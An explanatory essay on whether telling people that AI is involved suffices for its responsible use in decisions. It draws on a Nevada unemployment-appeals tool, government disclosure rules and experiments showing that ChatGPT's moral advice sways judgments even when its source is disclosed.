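# Is telling people that AI is involved enough for its responsible use in decisions?

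## What disclosure of AI involvement is and what it is meant to do

Disclosure of AI involvement means telling people that an artificial intelligence (AI) system is advising them, talking to them or helping to decide about them. Governments and intergovernmental bodies have written it into principles, statutes and guidance for public agencies. It is usually brief, such as a label in a chat window, a recorded line at the start of a phone call or a sentence in a letter. Researchers and regulators disagree about how much disclosure achieves, partly because they expect different things from it.

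Suppose a woman leaves her job and the benefits agency refuses her claim for unemployment benefit because it believes she left without good cause. She appeals, and a benefits officer holds a hearing. Afterwards, an AI system analyses the transcript and documents and recommends that he refuse the benefit, with a page of analysis. He can follow the recommendation or depart from it. The applicant later receives a letter with the outcome and, near the bottom, one sentence stating that an automated system assisted in the decision. The officer is the decision-maker, the person who receives AI advice and makes the decision. The applicant is the decision subject, the person the decision is about.

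The case is invented but closely resembles a real one. Nevada's employment department has contracted with Google for a tool that handles appeals of this kind. According to Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*, the tool recommends approving, denying or modifying a claim, and at least one human referee reviews each recommendation. In an award entry, Nevada DETR's *Transforming Public Service* (2025), the department claims that referees keep full authority over the final decision and that turnaround times fell by up to 75 percent. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reports that the tool had at times cited the wrong Nevada law and missed documents in the file. The department's director said that both faults were fixed, but that teaching the system to rule accurately was taking much longer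 than expected. Referees know that AI is involved, but claimants do not have to consent to its use, and state senator Dina Neal complained that it is used without their knowledge.

### Who learns what

The sentence at the bottom of the letter is an identity disclosure, which tells a person only that an AI system was involved. Most existing studies test this form by comparing a label with no label, according to *How to Disclose?* (2026), a study of crowdfunding campaigns. The paper itself defines AI disclosure more broadly, as revealing when and how AI contributes to a product, service or decision. An agency can also disclose more than AI's involvement. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) notes that an organisation can describe its general method, or the sources and limits of its data, while keeping its code private.

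Besides saying that AI was involved, the agency could reveal the system's role (whether it summarised the file, drafted the ruling or recommended an outcome), its reliability, its reasons in this appeal, and its purpose. Intent disclosure means telling people this purpose, including what someone has set the system up to achieve and on whose behalf. An applicant might read the letter differently if she knew that the agency had bought the system to clear a backlog. All these practices are forms of transparency, and the simplest is identity disclosure, which tells people only that AI is involved.

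The audience for a disclosure matters as much as its content. The officer, the applicant and the general public use the information differently, and an agency can inform one of them without informing another.

| What there is to know | Officer | Applicant | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| That AI is involved | Plain from his screen | One sentence in the letter | A notice on the agency's website |
| Its role | Whether the system summarises, drafts or recommends | How far the officer worked from its draft | Which kinds of appeal go through it |
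| Its reliability | How often it errs, and on what sort of case | Known faults that could touch her file | Test results and error rates |
| Its reasons | The evidence and the rule behind "refuse" | The findings that counted against her | The general criteria |
| Its purpose | What the agency wants from it | The same, in plain words | Why the agency bought it, and from whom |

Public bodies already make some of the disclosures in this table. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to notify people before a wholly or partly automated decision, explain the decision to them afterwards and publish an assessment of the system's impact. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that these duties cover a system that reviews benefit applications and recommends approval or denial,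 even though an officer makes the final decision. Australia has put more emphasis on informing the general public. After Robodebt, an automated scheme for recovering supposed welfare debts, a Royal Commission suggested that agencies explain on their websites that they use automated decision-making, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. Australian agencies also publish AI transparency statements. The categories in *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia* (2026) include whether AI recommends decisions to a human or makes them alone, how the agency monitors it, and whom the public can contact.

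American legislators also differ on who should receive disclosures. *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* (2026), a study of the risks of synthetic voices, includes a review of AI bills. Every proposed bill in the review requires some disclosure, but some require disclosure to users, some to the public as well, and one to the federal government.

The people who receive information do not always benefit from it. Weller (2017), in *Challenges for Transparency*, distinguished the audience of an explanation from its beneficiary and listed eight purposes that explanations serve. He judged six of them broadly good for society, provided the explanation is faithful to how the system works. The other two benefit the organisation that deploys the system, which explains a decision to make users comfortable enough to keep using the system or to get them to do something, such as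 buy a product. He illustrated the danger with a 1978 experiment in which researchers tried to jump the queue at a library copying machine. When they gave no reason, 60 percent of their requests succeeded. When they gave the empty reason "because I have to make copies", 93 percent did, almost as many as with a real reason. Refusing someone a benefit is very different from letting someone jump a photocopying queue, but the same concern applies. An agency could calm applicants without informing them by adding a reassuring paragraph about the technology that supports its officers.

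### Four jobs

People who call for disclosure tend to expect it to prevent deception, help people judge how far to rely on the AI, let people contest decisions, and make organisations answerable. All four aims have a basis in the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019, last revised in 2024), the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Its transparency principle covers making people aware that they are dealing with AI, helping them understand what a system can and cannot do, and giving them information that lets them challenge an output, while a separate principle covers accountability.

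Identity disclosure is best suited to preventing deception. *Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) warns that people who do not know they are talking to a machine may share sensitive information, place unwarranted trust in its advice or fall for a fraud. It adds that a persistent lack of transparency will erode trust in calls, texts and other remote communication. The same concern underlies Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which requires that people be told when they are interacting with an AI system. The risk is milder in the benefits case. A letter signed by the officer can leave the applicant believing that only a person worked through her file, and one clear sentence about the AI's involvement corrects that belief.

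Judging how far to rely on the AI is mainly the officer's problem. He can err by following a wrong recommendation (over-reliance) or rejecting a right one (under-reliance). Avoiding both errors, which is called appropriate reliance, requires him to know something about when the system fails. Nevada's contract required the tool's decisions to be correct, in state workers' judgment, nine times out of ten, The Nevada Independent reported. At exactly that rate, one recommendation in ten would be wrong, and a label reading "generated by AI" would not show which one.

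To contest the decision, the applicant needs more than a sentence mentioning an automated system, which gives her a reason to ask questions but very little to put in an appeal. Weller's list includes explaining a particular decision to the person it affects, so that she can check whether the system worked properly and mount a meaningful challenge. Draft rules in Colorado suggest what a fuller letter might contain. According to Duane Morris' *Colorado’s Proposed Rules Require Meaningful Human Review And Reconsideration Of Employment Decisions* (2026), a notice to someone who was decided against would give the AI tool's purpose, the main factors behind its output, and the relative roles of the tool and the human reviewers. The law firm writes for employers, but the underlying act also covers public benefits.

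Answerability also depends on people other than the two in the case, such as auditors, courts and journalists. They have to be able to find out that the agency uses the system, trace what it did and identify who was in charge of it. The OECD accordingly asks for traceability of datasets, processes and decisions, which requires record-keeping as much as disclosure. Australia's official AI ethics principles, reprinted in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), treat transparency, contestability and accountability as three separate principles, so an agency can meet the first and still fall short on the other two.

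### Responsible use, and what "not sufficient" means

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) directly stated the claim in dispute in the last sentence of the abstract of *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*: "Transparency, however, is not sufficient to enable the responsible use of AI." They drew this conclusion from an experiment on moral advice, and by transparency they meant identity disclosure, telling people that the advice comes from a bot. They did not define responsible use. Their claim is easy to defend if responsible use means good decisions all round, but much harder to defend if it means only that nobody is misled.

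For the benefits appeal, responsible use can be spelled out as four conditions:

- the officer weighs the advice properly;
- the judgment remains the officer's own;
- the applicant can challenge the result;
- someone answers for errors.

An officer can meet one of the first two conditions without meeting the other. One who signs every recommendation unread will show perfect reliance for as long as the system happens to be right, without having judged anything. Another may think hard about each file and still reject good advice. The second condition also matters to public lawyers because legislators often leave a decision open so that officials can fit it to the person in front of them. "Good cause" for leaving a job is the kind of standard that calls for such judgment. According to guidance from Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel (OPC, 2025), parliamentary committees there examine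 bills that authorise automated decisions for the risk that a system will apply fixed criteria inflexibly where the decision should depend on the merits of each case. That guidance concerns systems that decide by themselves, but an officer who always defers to a recommendation brings about much the same result.

Whether the referee uses his own judgment also affects what the applicant can do later. TechSpot's *Nevada will use Google's AI to help decide if people should receive* quotes Elizabeth Carmona, an attorney with Nevada Legal Services, as saying that a district court hearing a further appeal cannot substitute its judgment for the referee's on questions of fact. If the referee has adopted a mistaken finding from the system, it is treated as a human finding, and a court may be unable to undo it.

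Something is necessary for a result if the result cannot happen without it, and sufficient if it guarantees the result by itself. Suppose that the applicant's file contains an email in which her employer admits to halving her hours. The system misses it and recommends refusal, and the officer, who has a dozen more appeals to finish that day, signs. Identity disclosure is complete, because the officer could see that the recommendation came from an AI system, and the agency informed the applicant in its letter and everyone else on its website. The decision is still wrong, and no person has weighed the email, so identity disclosure does not guarantee responsible use. Disclosure can still be useful, since the sentence in the letter may prompt the applicant to ask which documents the system read.

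Whether disclosure is necessary is harder to settle. If the agency had left that sentence out but given its findings in full and offered a fresh hearing, the applicant could have produced the email and won without hearing about the AI. Identity disclosure was therefore not strictly necessary to correct her own case. It is much harder to do without when the same fault affects many cases. If the system applies a repealed rule to thousands of appeals, people who each believe that an individual officer misread the law have no reason to compare their letters.

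Whether disclosure is enough can therefore depend on its purpose. A plain sentence that the applicant reads and understands may be enough to prevent deception. The same sentence does not change how the officer relies on the AI's analysis, because he knew about the AI before he read the analysis.

Krügel and colleagues write that people interacting with a bot should always know it. In *AI-Powered Moral Advisors*, slides for a talk later that year, Ostermaier, Uhl and Krügel (2023) called transparency "a necessary but not sufficient condition for a responsible use of AI". The slides also contain a variant of the 2023 sentence, that transparency, human oversight or disclosure "do not ensure" responsible use. Hardly any single safeguard could ensure it, including training the officer or providing a right of appeal. The abstract makes the stronger claim that disclosure is not "sufficient to enable"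 responsible use. On that reading, even an officer who wants to use the system well needs more than the knowledge that it is an AI.

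## The argument that disclosure is not enough, premise by premise

A label on a recommendation does not correct the recommendation. If it protects the officer in the benefits appeal from a mistake, it does so by changing what he does, and that takes five steps:

1. The information is new to him.
2. He notices it.
3. He takes it as a reason for care.
4. He adjusts by the right amount, rejecting more of the wrong recommendations while keeping the right ones.
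5. He has the time to check the file and the authority to overrule the system.

The argument that disclosure is not enough then runs as follows:

- Disclosure protects a decision-maker only if every step holds.
- In common settings, at least one step fails.
- Therefore, in those settings, disclosure alone does not protect the decision-maker.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them. It applies only in settings where a step fails. Suppose a friendly voice on the phone offers a pensioner an insurance policy, and the call opens with a statement that the caller is a machine. She did not know this, she can hardly miss it, and she can hang up if it makes her wary. Disclosure alone may be enough for her. People do act on such information. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) reports that Luo and colleagues found in 2019 that a chatbot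 sold as well as a professional human agent, but that purchases fell once it disclosed that it was a machine. The fall in purchases does not show that customers decided better, since some of them may have turned down a product that suited them.

### New information, and noticing it

The first step already fails for the officer, because he knows he is using an AI system. Anyone who types a question into a chatbot knows this too.

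One can object that a reminder may work even when it tells people nothing new. Drivers know that speeding is dangerous, and a sign outside a school still slows some of them down. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) provides some support for this. The researchers asked 400 American crowdworkers to answer two hard logic questions from the law school admission test (LSAT) and to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographs of jars. Participants answered each question alone, received advice from the language model GPT-4o that was good or bad at random, and answered again. For one group, all advice ended with the same sentence, which reminded them to verify the information because the chatbot might not know their full context. On the logic questions, this group followed bad advice less often and good advice more often than the group without the sentence.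 Neither of the two more elaborate interventions the researchers tested produced a significant improvement of this kind.

This is the best evidence against the argument, but it does not support a bare label, because the sentence contained an instruction to check the answer and a reason to do so, which a label saying only that AI is involved lacks. The sentence also made no such difference with the jars.

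The experiment also doesn't show that people would keep noticing the sentence. Participants saw it four times, in a session that typically lasted about ten minutes. Bo and colleagues doubt that the effect would survive long use, because of alarm fatigue: people learn to ignore warnings that keep proving unfounded. The officer would see the same line on every appeal, and most of the recommendations would be right.

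### A reason for care, or for confidence

Someone who notices that advice comes from an AI system may become more careful, but may also conclude that the advice is probably better than a person's. Psychologists study this by asking a participant for an estimate, showing them advice and asking for a final estimate. They then calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

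Suppose the officer has to estimate how much a claimant earned each week. He first thinks $200, the system suggests $300, and he settles on $250. The weight of advice is (250 − 200) / (300 − 200), or 0.5. It would have been 0 if he had stayed at $200 and 1 if he had moved to $300. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains that for decisions without numbers, researchers often count how often people switch to the advised answer. Both measures show how much people followed the advice, but not whether they should have. If the claimant actually earned $200, for example, the officer should have ignored the advice.

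Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, used this measure to test what a label does. They asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, then gave them all the same advice, 163 pounds. Some participants read that an algorithm had computed the figure, and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. The average weight of advice was 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for the people. Mentioning an algorithm therefore made participants rely on the advice more, the opposite of what a protective label needs to do. The extra reliance helped them in this case because the advice was only one pound off the true weight.

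The effect does not hold everywhere. Logg and colleagues found that experienced professional forecasters relied less on algorithmic advice than lay people did, which made them less accurate. Earlier experiments by other researchers showed that people turn away from an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 participants gave AI advisers slightly less weight than a human expert, but the differences, of 0.03 and 0.06, were too small to distinguish from chance. As the paper notes, this does not establish equivalence. That would require an equivalence test, which can show that an effect is smaller than a limit fixed in advance.

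Research on financial advice gives the objector better evidence. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), participants rated expert advice above AI advice on most dimensions even when they weren't told the source. When the advice carried an AI label, they also rated the two differently on readability and perceived risk, which suggests that the label may have made them read more closely. The paper still concludes that disclosure has limited effects and that judging AI advice well takes more than knowing its source. In *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), source labels mainly changed how much readers thought the source knew.

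The third step therefore holds for some people and not for others, and an agency that gives everyone the same one-sentence disclosure cannot choose for whom it holds. People who think less of an adviser may still follow its advice. Participants in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) thought ChatGPT less authoritative than a human moral advisor but followed its advice about as much. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) distinguish trust, an attitude to a system, from reliance, which is what people do with its recommendations.

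### Distrust is not appropriate reliance

Suppose the label does make the officer more cautious. He decides 100 appeals, each of which has a right answer of yes or no, and the system's recommendation is right in 80 of them. At first he accepts 90 percent of all recommendations and cannot tell the right ones from the wrong ones, so he accepts 72 of the 80 right ones and 18 of the 20 wrong ones. He rejects the other two wrong ones, which gives the right result because there are only two possible answers, so he decides 74 appeals correctly.

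Now the agency adds a label, and he becomes warier of everything the system produces. His acceptance rate drops to 70 percent for good and bad recommendations alike. He accepts 14 errors instead of 18, but he rejects 24 good recommendations instead of 8, and decides only 62 appeals correctly. With a different safeguard that helped him catch ten of the errors he used to accept and changed nothing else, he would decide 84 correctly.

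| What the officer does | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Accepts 90 percent | 72 | 18 | 8 | 2 | 74 |
| Accepts 70 percent after the label | 56 | 14 | 24 | 6 | 62 |
| Catches ten more errors | 72 | 8 | 8 | 12 | 84 |

The figures in the second and third rows come from a formula that Schoeffer and colleagues give for a person who cannot tell right recommendations from wrong ones:

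share correct = acceptance rate × AI accuracy + (1 − acceptance rate) × (1 − AI accuracy)

Suppose a system is right 80 percent of the time and an officer accepts its right and wrong recommendations at the same rate. Each ten-point drop in that rate means six fewer correct decisions in every hundred. An officer who accepts 90 percent therefore makes fewer correct decisions than one who accepts everything, and neither can do better than the system alone. Only the officer who catches more errors improves on the system's accuracy.

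General distrust lowers the acceptance rate for all advice, but appropriate reliance depends on how much more often a person accepts right advice than wrong advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines it similarly, as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and to act on the difference. Bo and colleagues measure it by dividing the rate at which people follow good advice by the rate at which they follow bad advice. In the example, that ratio is 1 both before the label (90 percent over 90 percent) and after it (70 over 70). It rises to 2.25 with the safeguard that catches errors, because the officer still accepts 90 percent of the right recommendations but only 40 percent of the wrong ones.

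The example oversimplifies the officer's decisions. A trained officer has some ability to spot a bad recommendation, and a label might make him use it. At an acceptance rate of 70 percent, he could get anywhere from 50 to 90 appeals right, depending on which recommendations he rejects. The acceptance rate also overstates reliance, because an officer who had already decided to refuse the claim when he saw the word "refuse" was not relying on the system. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that researchers cannot infer reliance when a person's first decision and the advice agree.

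General distrust can also do more good than harm. The label in the example stops the officer from accepting four wrong recommendations but leads him to reject sixteen correct ones, so it helps overall if accepting a wrong recommendation does more than four times the harm of rejecting a correct one. That could be true in medicine, where following bad advice might kill a patient while ignoring good advice leads to a repeat test. It seems unlikely in benefit appeals, where rejecting a correct recommendation to approve a claim also leaves someone without money. If the system were wrong more often than right, a blanket warning would help because the officer would decide better the less he listened to it.

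To find out which twenty recommendations are wrong, the officer usually has to check the file. A reminder might prompt him to do that, which may be why the disclaimer helped on the LSAT questions, where a careful reader can follow the argument and find the flaw, but not with the jars, where many of the beans were hidden. Even on the LSAT questions, participants could have done much better. Across all groups, they got 36 percent right alone and 46 percent with advice, but would have got 62 percent had they always chosen correctly between their own answer and the advice. A warning tied to particular cases is more promising because it gives people information about the case in front of them. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* also cites a 2025 study by DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues, in which warning and endorsement cues helped people adjust AI forecasts for outliers.

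### Time and authority

An officer who suspects a recommendation is wrong still has to act on that suspicion. If checking a file properly takes forty minutes and he has ten, his suspicion will not help the applicant much. Schoeffer and colleagues list time constraints, along with perceived risk and self-confidence, among the factors that can determine how people rely on AI, whatever they think of it. They cite earlier research for this and did not test it themselves, so the evidence is weaker here than for the other steps. Bo and colleagues do show that care takes time. When they removed the final answer from the advice and left participants to work it out, participants got better at keeping their own answer when the advice was bad, but took significantly longer.

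People can lack authority in practice even when the rules grant it. If an agency lets officers depart from any recommendation but asks for a written justification only when they do, busy officers have a reason to agree because agreeing is quicker.

Training, explanations and second opinions would fail just as badly as a label with an officer who has no time to use them, which is a good reason to look at caseloads before buying a new safeguard. A defender of disclosure might argue from this that the label is not to blame, but would still be conceding that disclosure alone does not protect the decision-maker.

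### Slower ways for disclosure to work

The premise that every step must hold is easier to dispute than the claim that some step usually fails, partly because it treats protection as all or nothing. A label that led one officer in ten to open the file would prevent some wrong decisions. The premise is plausible only if protection means something a decision-maker or an applicant can rely on.

The more serious objection is that disclosure may work even if the officer handling a case never notices the label, because it can slowly bring scrutiny from institutions and the public. A notice on a website may lead a journalist to ask for error rates, a legislator to call a hearing or a lawyer to compare the letters of several clients. In Nevada, reporters and state senators have already questioned the appeals tool. An agency that expects such questions may also test a system more thoroughly before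 using it, or decide not to buy it.

The premise is therefore false as a general claim about disclosure. It stands if limited to the decision at hand, where disclosure protects the officer from the mistake only if the five steps hold. This narrower version still matters a great deal to the applicant whose email the system missed, because a reform two years later will not help her pay her rent unless somebody also reopens her case.

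The slow route also needs somebody outside the agency with access to its records and the power to change something, so identity disclosure is at most a starting point. Participants in a Swiss project seem to have moved towards that view. Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI*, ran six workshops at Geneva University Hospitals, each with 20 to 29 participants, including clinicians, patients, students and other staff. When participants discussed trust at the start, they stressed knowing the sources and knowing that AI was in use. By the end they were talking about traceability, auditability, human oversight and documentation. When they sorted possible transparency measures by importance, 84 percent called the ability to request human review essential, the highest share for any item. The participants were volunteers at a single hospital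 stating preferences, so the project doesn't show whether outside scrutiny improves decisions. For now, the case for the slow route depends more on reasoning and on episodes like Nevada's than on measurement.

### When there is no agreed right answer

All the counts so far depend on someone knowing the right answer, because without some such standard nobody can say that over-reliance has occurred. Bo and colleagues had an answer key for the LSAT questions and had counted the 403 chickpeas in one of their jars.

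Part of the officer's work meets this condition. A document can settle whether the employer halved the applicant's hours. But if she quit to look after a dying friend, two conscientious officers who agree on every fact might disagree about whether she had good cause to leave. Moral dilemmas are a purer example of such disagreement. Thoughtful people disagree about whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and an experimenter has no answer key to mark them against. A philosopher who believes that such questions have right answers can still say that someone followed bad advice, but cannot fill in the table of 100 cases to everyone's satisfaction.

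Advice can nonetheless change a person's moral judgment or conduct, whether or not it gives good reasons for the change. Such a change is called moral influence. It isn't always bad, since advice can point out a consideration the person had missed. It becomes worrying when the judgment stops being the person's own. Suppose two applicants have identical stories, the system recommends refusing one on Monday and approving the other on Tuesday, and the officer agrees both times. We can tell that the recommendation, not the story, decided the outcomes, even if we don't know which outcome was right.

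The fourth step, adjusting by the right amount, is also harder to define for moral advice. With the appeals, it meant rejecting the wrong recommendations and keeping the others. With a dilemma, it is unclear how much someone should discount an argument because a machine produced it, since a good argument is good whoever makes it. Researchers can still test whether disclosure reduces the advice's influence. They can give two groups opposite advice on the same dilemma, tell some people in each group that it comes from a chatbot, and check whether the two groups' judgments differ less among those who were told.

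## Experiments on moral advice from AI

Krügel and colleagues base their claim that disclosure is not enough on an experiment they ran in December 2022. Two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, they asked it whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, varying the wording and starting a new conversation each time. Some answers argued for the sacrifice and others against it. The researchers kept three of each to use as moral advice.

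They then recruited 1,851 US residents online and gave each of them one of two versions of the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the switch version, someone can divert it onto a track where it will kill one person. In the bridge version, the only way to stop it is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Utilitarians, who judge acts by their effect on everyone's welfare, tend to accept the sacrifice in both versions. Most people approve of using the switch but not of pushing the stranger.

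Before judging, each participant read one of the six answers. The researchers told some participants that it came from ChatGPT, "an AI-powered chatbot, which uses deep learning to talk like a human". For the others, they removed every reference to ChatGPT and attributed the same answer to "a moral advisor". The experiment had 24 conditions, which combined two dilemmas, two directions of advice, two named sources and three versions of each answer.

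After giving their judgment, participants answered two multiple-choice questions about who had given the advice and what it was. As announced in advance, the researchers analysed only the 767 participants (41 percent) who answered both correctly. In the bridge dilemma, 72 percent thought it right to push the stranger when a moral advisor favoured it, compared with 17 percent when the advisor opposed it. With ChatGPT named as the source, the figures were 63 and 25 percent. The advice therefore determined the majority view, whether or not participants knew that a chatbot had written it. Advice from either named source also significantly changed judgments in the switch dilemma.

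### How much the label reduced the influence

There is good evidence that AI advice still sways people when its source is disclosed. Krügel and colleagues also concluded that the influence was "almost the same" with and without disclosure, which is more doubtful. In the bridge dilemma, the gap between people who got opposite advice was 55 points when the researchers attributed the advice to a moral advisor and 38 points when they attributed it to ChatGPT.

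The difference between those gaps narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.054). If disclosure had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about five times in a hundred. The result establishes neither that disclosure reduced the influence nor that the influence was equal, and the researchers report no equivalence test. A rough calculation from their figures gives a 95 percent interval from no reduction to a reduction of about 34 points, more than half the influence.

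The same researchers returned to the bridge dilemma in May 2023 for *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*. They reused two of the 2022 answers and showed some participants the recommendation without the argument for it. The analysis covered 1,269 people who had passed the same two checks.

| Bridge dilemma | Named source | Approve after advice to push | Approve after advice not to push | Gap in points |
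|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022, with argument | Moral advisor | 72% | 17% | 55 |
| December 2022, with argument | ChatGPT | 63% | 25% | 38 |
| May 2023, with argument | Moral advisor | 75% | 18% | 57 |
| May 2023, with argument | ChatGPT | 70% | 27% | 43 |
| May 2023, without argument | Moral advisor | 78% | 19% | 59 |
| May 2023, without argument | ChatGPT | 77% | 23% | 54 |

The gap is smaller when the advice is attributed to ChatGPT in all three comparisons, by 17, 14 and 5 points. The follow-up paper reports no significant differences, but it tests the two directions of advice separately. If disclosure weakens advice, it lowers approval slightly in one group and raises it slightly in the other, and separate tests can miss such small changes. The average reduction across the three comparisons, weighted by precision, is about 11 points, with a rough 95 percent interval of 3 to 19.

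That estimate relies on rounded percentages from one research team and one dilemma. In the switch dilemma, the difference was tiny and in the opposite direction. Still, the bridge results fit a modest protective effect of disclosure better than no effect. Most of the influence remained, since even the smallest gap when the advice was attributed to ChatGPT was 38 points.

However, the experiments compared an AI label with a "moral advisor" label, rather than with no label. "Moral advisor" suggests some expertise, so part of the reduction may come from losing the advisor's authority rather than from learning that AI was involved. Including a third group that read the advice with no source would have come closer to testing the effect of a disclosure law.

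Excluding everyone who failed the checks also affects the result. The remaining participants had all noticed who advised them, so disclosure had a better chance of working than it would with people who skim past a label. But people who ignore advice are probably more likely to forget it, so excluding them could make advice look more influential than it is. It is also unknown what participants took the label to mean. According to an expert reaction from Science Media Centre Spain, the paper does not report how well they understood how ChatGPT produces its answers.

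### Whether people know that advice has influenced them

Krügel and colleagues asked participants whether they would have made the same judgment without the advice, and 80 percent said yes. Participants estimated that only 67 percent of the others would have judged the same way without it. Most (79 percent) also considered themselves more ethical than the other participants.

The researchers inferred from the answers what judgment each person claimed they would have made without advice. The advice was assigned at random, so these claimed judgments should have been about the same in both groups if people could accurately account for its influence. They still differed according to the advice, in both dilemmas and for both named sources. The researchers concluded that people underestimate how much ChatGPT influences them.

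The 80 percent figure does not show this on its own. In the bridge dilemma with ChatGPT named, 63 percent approved of pushing the stranger after advice in favour, and 25 percent after advice against. If 44 percent would have approved without advice, each kind of advice shifted approval by 19 points. If no one reacted against the advice, the other 81 percent in each group would have judged the same without it, which is almost exactly the share who claimed this across the whole experiment.

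Participants were about right overall on how many of them had changed their minds, but wrong about which ones. Correcting the answers of those who admitted an influence did not close the gap between the groups, as it would have if they had been the people the advice swayed.

Some participants may have known that the advice swayed them but preferred not to say so, having just committed themselves to a judgment. The experiment cannot distinguish them from participants who did not know. In either case, an agency would learn little by asking its officers whether a recommendation had influenced them.

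### Advice from a source that people have reason to distrust

Labelling advice as AI-generated gives people no particular reason to doubt it. In *Zombies in the Loop?*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2022) had already tried giving people such a reason. In March 2021 they asked participants to imagine choosing between a friend and a stranger, for instance as a recruiter who thinks the stranger is better qualified but feels obliged to the friend. Other participants had to decide who would get a place on a kidney waiting list or which of two suspicious firms to raid. An adviser stated that favouring the friend was or was not ethically acceptable. The researchers analysed answers from 1,593 people across three studies.

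The researchers varied what participants learned about the adviser. Some read that an algorithm imitated decisions based on the judgments of impartial human advisers, some that those judgments came from convicted criminals, and some that nobody knew what the algorithm's advice was based on. For comparison, other participants got advice from an impartial person or a convicted criminal.

| Adviser | Favour the friend when advised it is acceptable | Favour the friend when advised it is not | Gap in points |
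|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial person | 43% | 23% | 20 |
| Algorithm imitating impartial people | 34% | 20% | 14 |
| Algorithm with an unknown basis | 32% | 21% | 11 |
| Algorithm imitating convicted criminals | 36% | 15% | 21 |
| Convicted criminal | 27% | 28% | −1 |

Participants disregarded the criminal's advice but followed the algorithm that imitated criminals about as much as they followed an impartial person. The result bears on more than disclosing that an adviser is an algorithm, because participants had also learned something specific about where its advice came from.

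The contrast between the criminal and the algorithm is weaker than it looks. Krügel and colleagues ran the algorithm conditions first and the human ones afterwards, so participants were not randomly assigned to a type of adviser, and the second batch contained many more men. They did randomize the direction of the advice within each batch, so this problem does not affect the 21-point gap for the algorithm. Following the advice was not necessarily foolish, though. Krügel and colleagues concede that a criminal may know what is right, and a participant might reasonably think that training a machine on many people's judgments reduces the influence of the worst ones.

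The set-up also differs from an office because participants read that no one would ever learn whether they had followed the advice. An officer who has to sign a ruling and defend it on appeal has a reason to be careful that the participants lacked.

### Advice to lie for money

All these judgments were hypothetical. Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023), in *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, measured what people did with money at stake. Their 1,817 participants rolled a die in private and reported the result, knowing that pay rose with the number reported, from £0.50 for a one to £3 for a six. The researchers paid a randomly chosen tenth of them. Nobody could check individual reports, but honest reports from a large group should average 3.5.

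Some participants first read advice that encouraged either honest reporting or lying. People wrote some of the advice, and GPT-J, a language model that the researchers had trained further on the human texts, generated the rest. Without advice, reports averaged 3.98, so some people were already lying. After AI advice to lie, reports averaged 4.59 among participants who did not know the source and 4.61 among those who did, both about 15 percent higher than without advice. Human advice to lie had much the same effect.

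This experiment tests disclosure more precisely than the trolley studies do. The difference between the informed and uninformed groups was 0.02, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.244 to 0.286. The advice had raised reports by 0.61, so the data are compatible with disclosure reducing that effect by up to two-fifths or increasing it by almost half. Disclosure is very unlikely to have removed the effect.

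Leib and colleagues did, however, tell the uninformed participants that there was a 50 percent chance that an algorithm had written the advice, fearing that people would otherwise assume a human author. The experiment therefore compares people who knew the source of the advice with people who suspected it might be AI. Someone who had no idea that AI might be involved could react more strongly to finding out.

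Unlike the trolley problem, the task had a clear moral standard, and the advice led people to break it. But after AI advice to be honest, reports averaged 4.00, almost the same as with no advice. People seem to have followed the advice only when doing so paid more.

### Where the influence does not appear

Krügel's team had no group that judged the trolley dilemmas without advice, so they could not tell which advice had shifted participants' judgments. Ikeda (2024) added such a group in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*. He first asked 111 people in Japan to answer several tasks without advice. He then gave 1,814 others one task each, along with advice from GPT-4, a later model behind ChatGPT, and attributed the advice either to ChatGPT or to a human expert.

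In the switch dilemma, 50.5 percent of participants approved of the sacrifice without advice, and advice moved people in both directions. In the bridge dilemma, only 22.5 percent approved without advice, and advice made no significant difference, although the American participants had moved most in this dilemma. Ikeda suggests that reasoning may have little effect on a judgment that comes from strong negative feelings, and that Japanese participants may have been especially resistant to being talked into pushing someone. Ikeda also analysed all 1,814 responses, including those from inattentive people, which would dilute any effect. Krügel's team kept only participants who remembered the advice, which may have inflated the effect.

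Ikeda's other tasks gave mixed results too:

- People choosing between 90,000 yen now and 100,000 yen in a year followed advice to wait, whoever gave it. Advice to take the smaller sum at once moved them when it came from an expert but not when it came from ChatGPT.
- People choosing between a male surgeon with 20 years of experience and a female surgeon with 30 mostly chose the woman when they had no advice. Advice to choose the man made more people choose him, whether it came from ChatGPT or an expert, while advice to choose the woman changed little.

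The money task is a rare case in which the named source mattered. Ikeda thinks participants may have distrusted an AI system when it recommended the lower sum, because that advice looked bad on its face.

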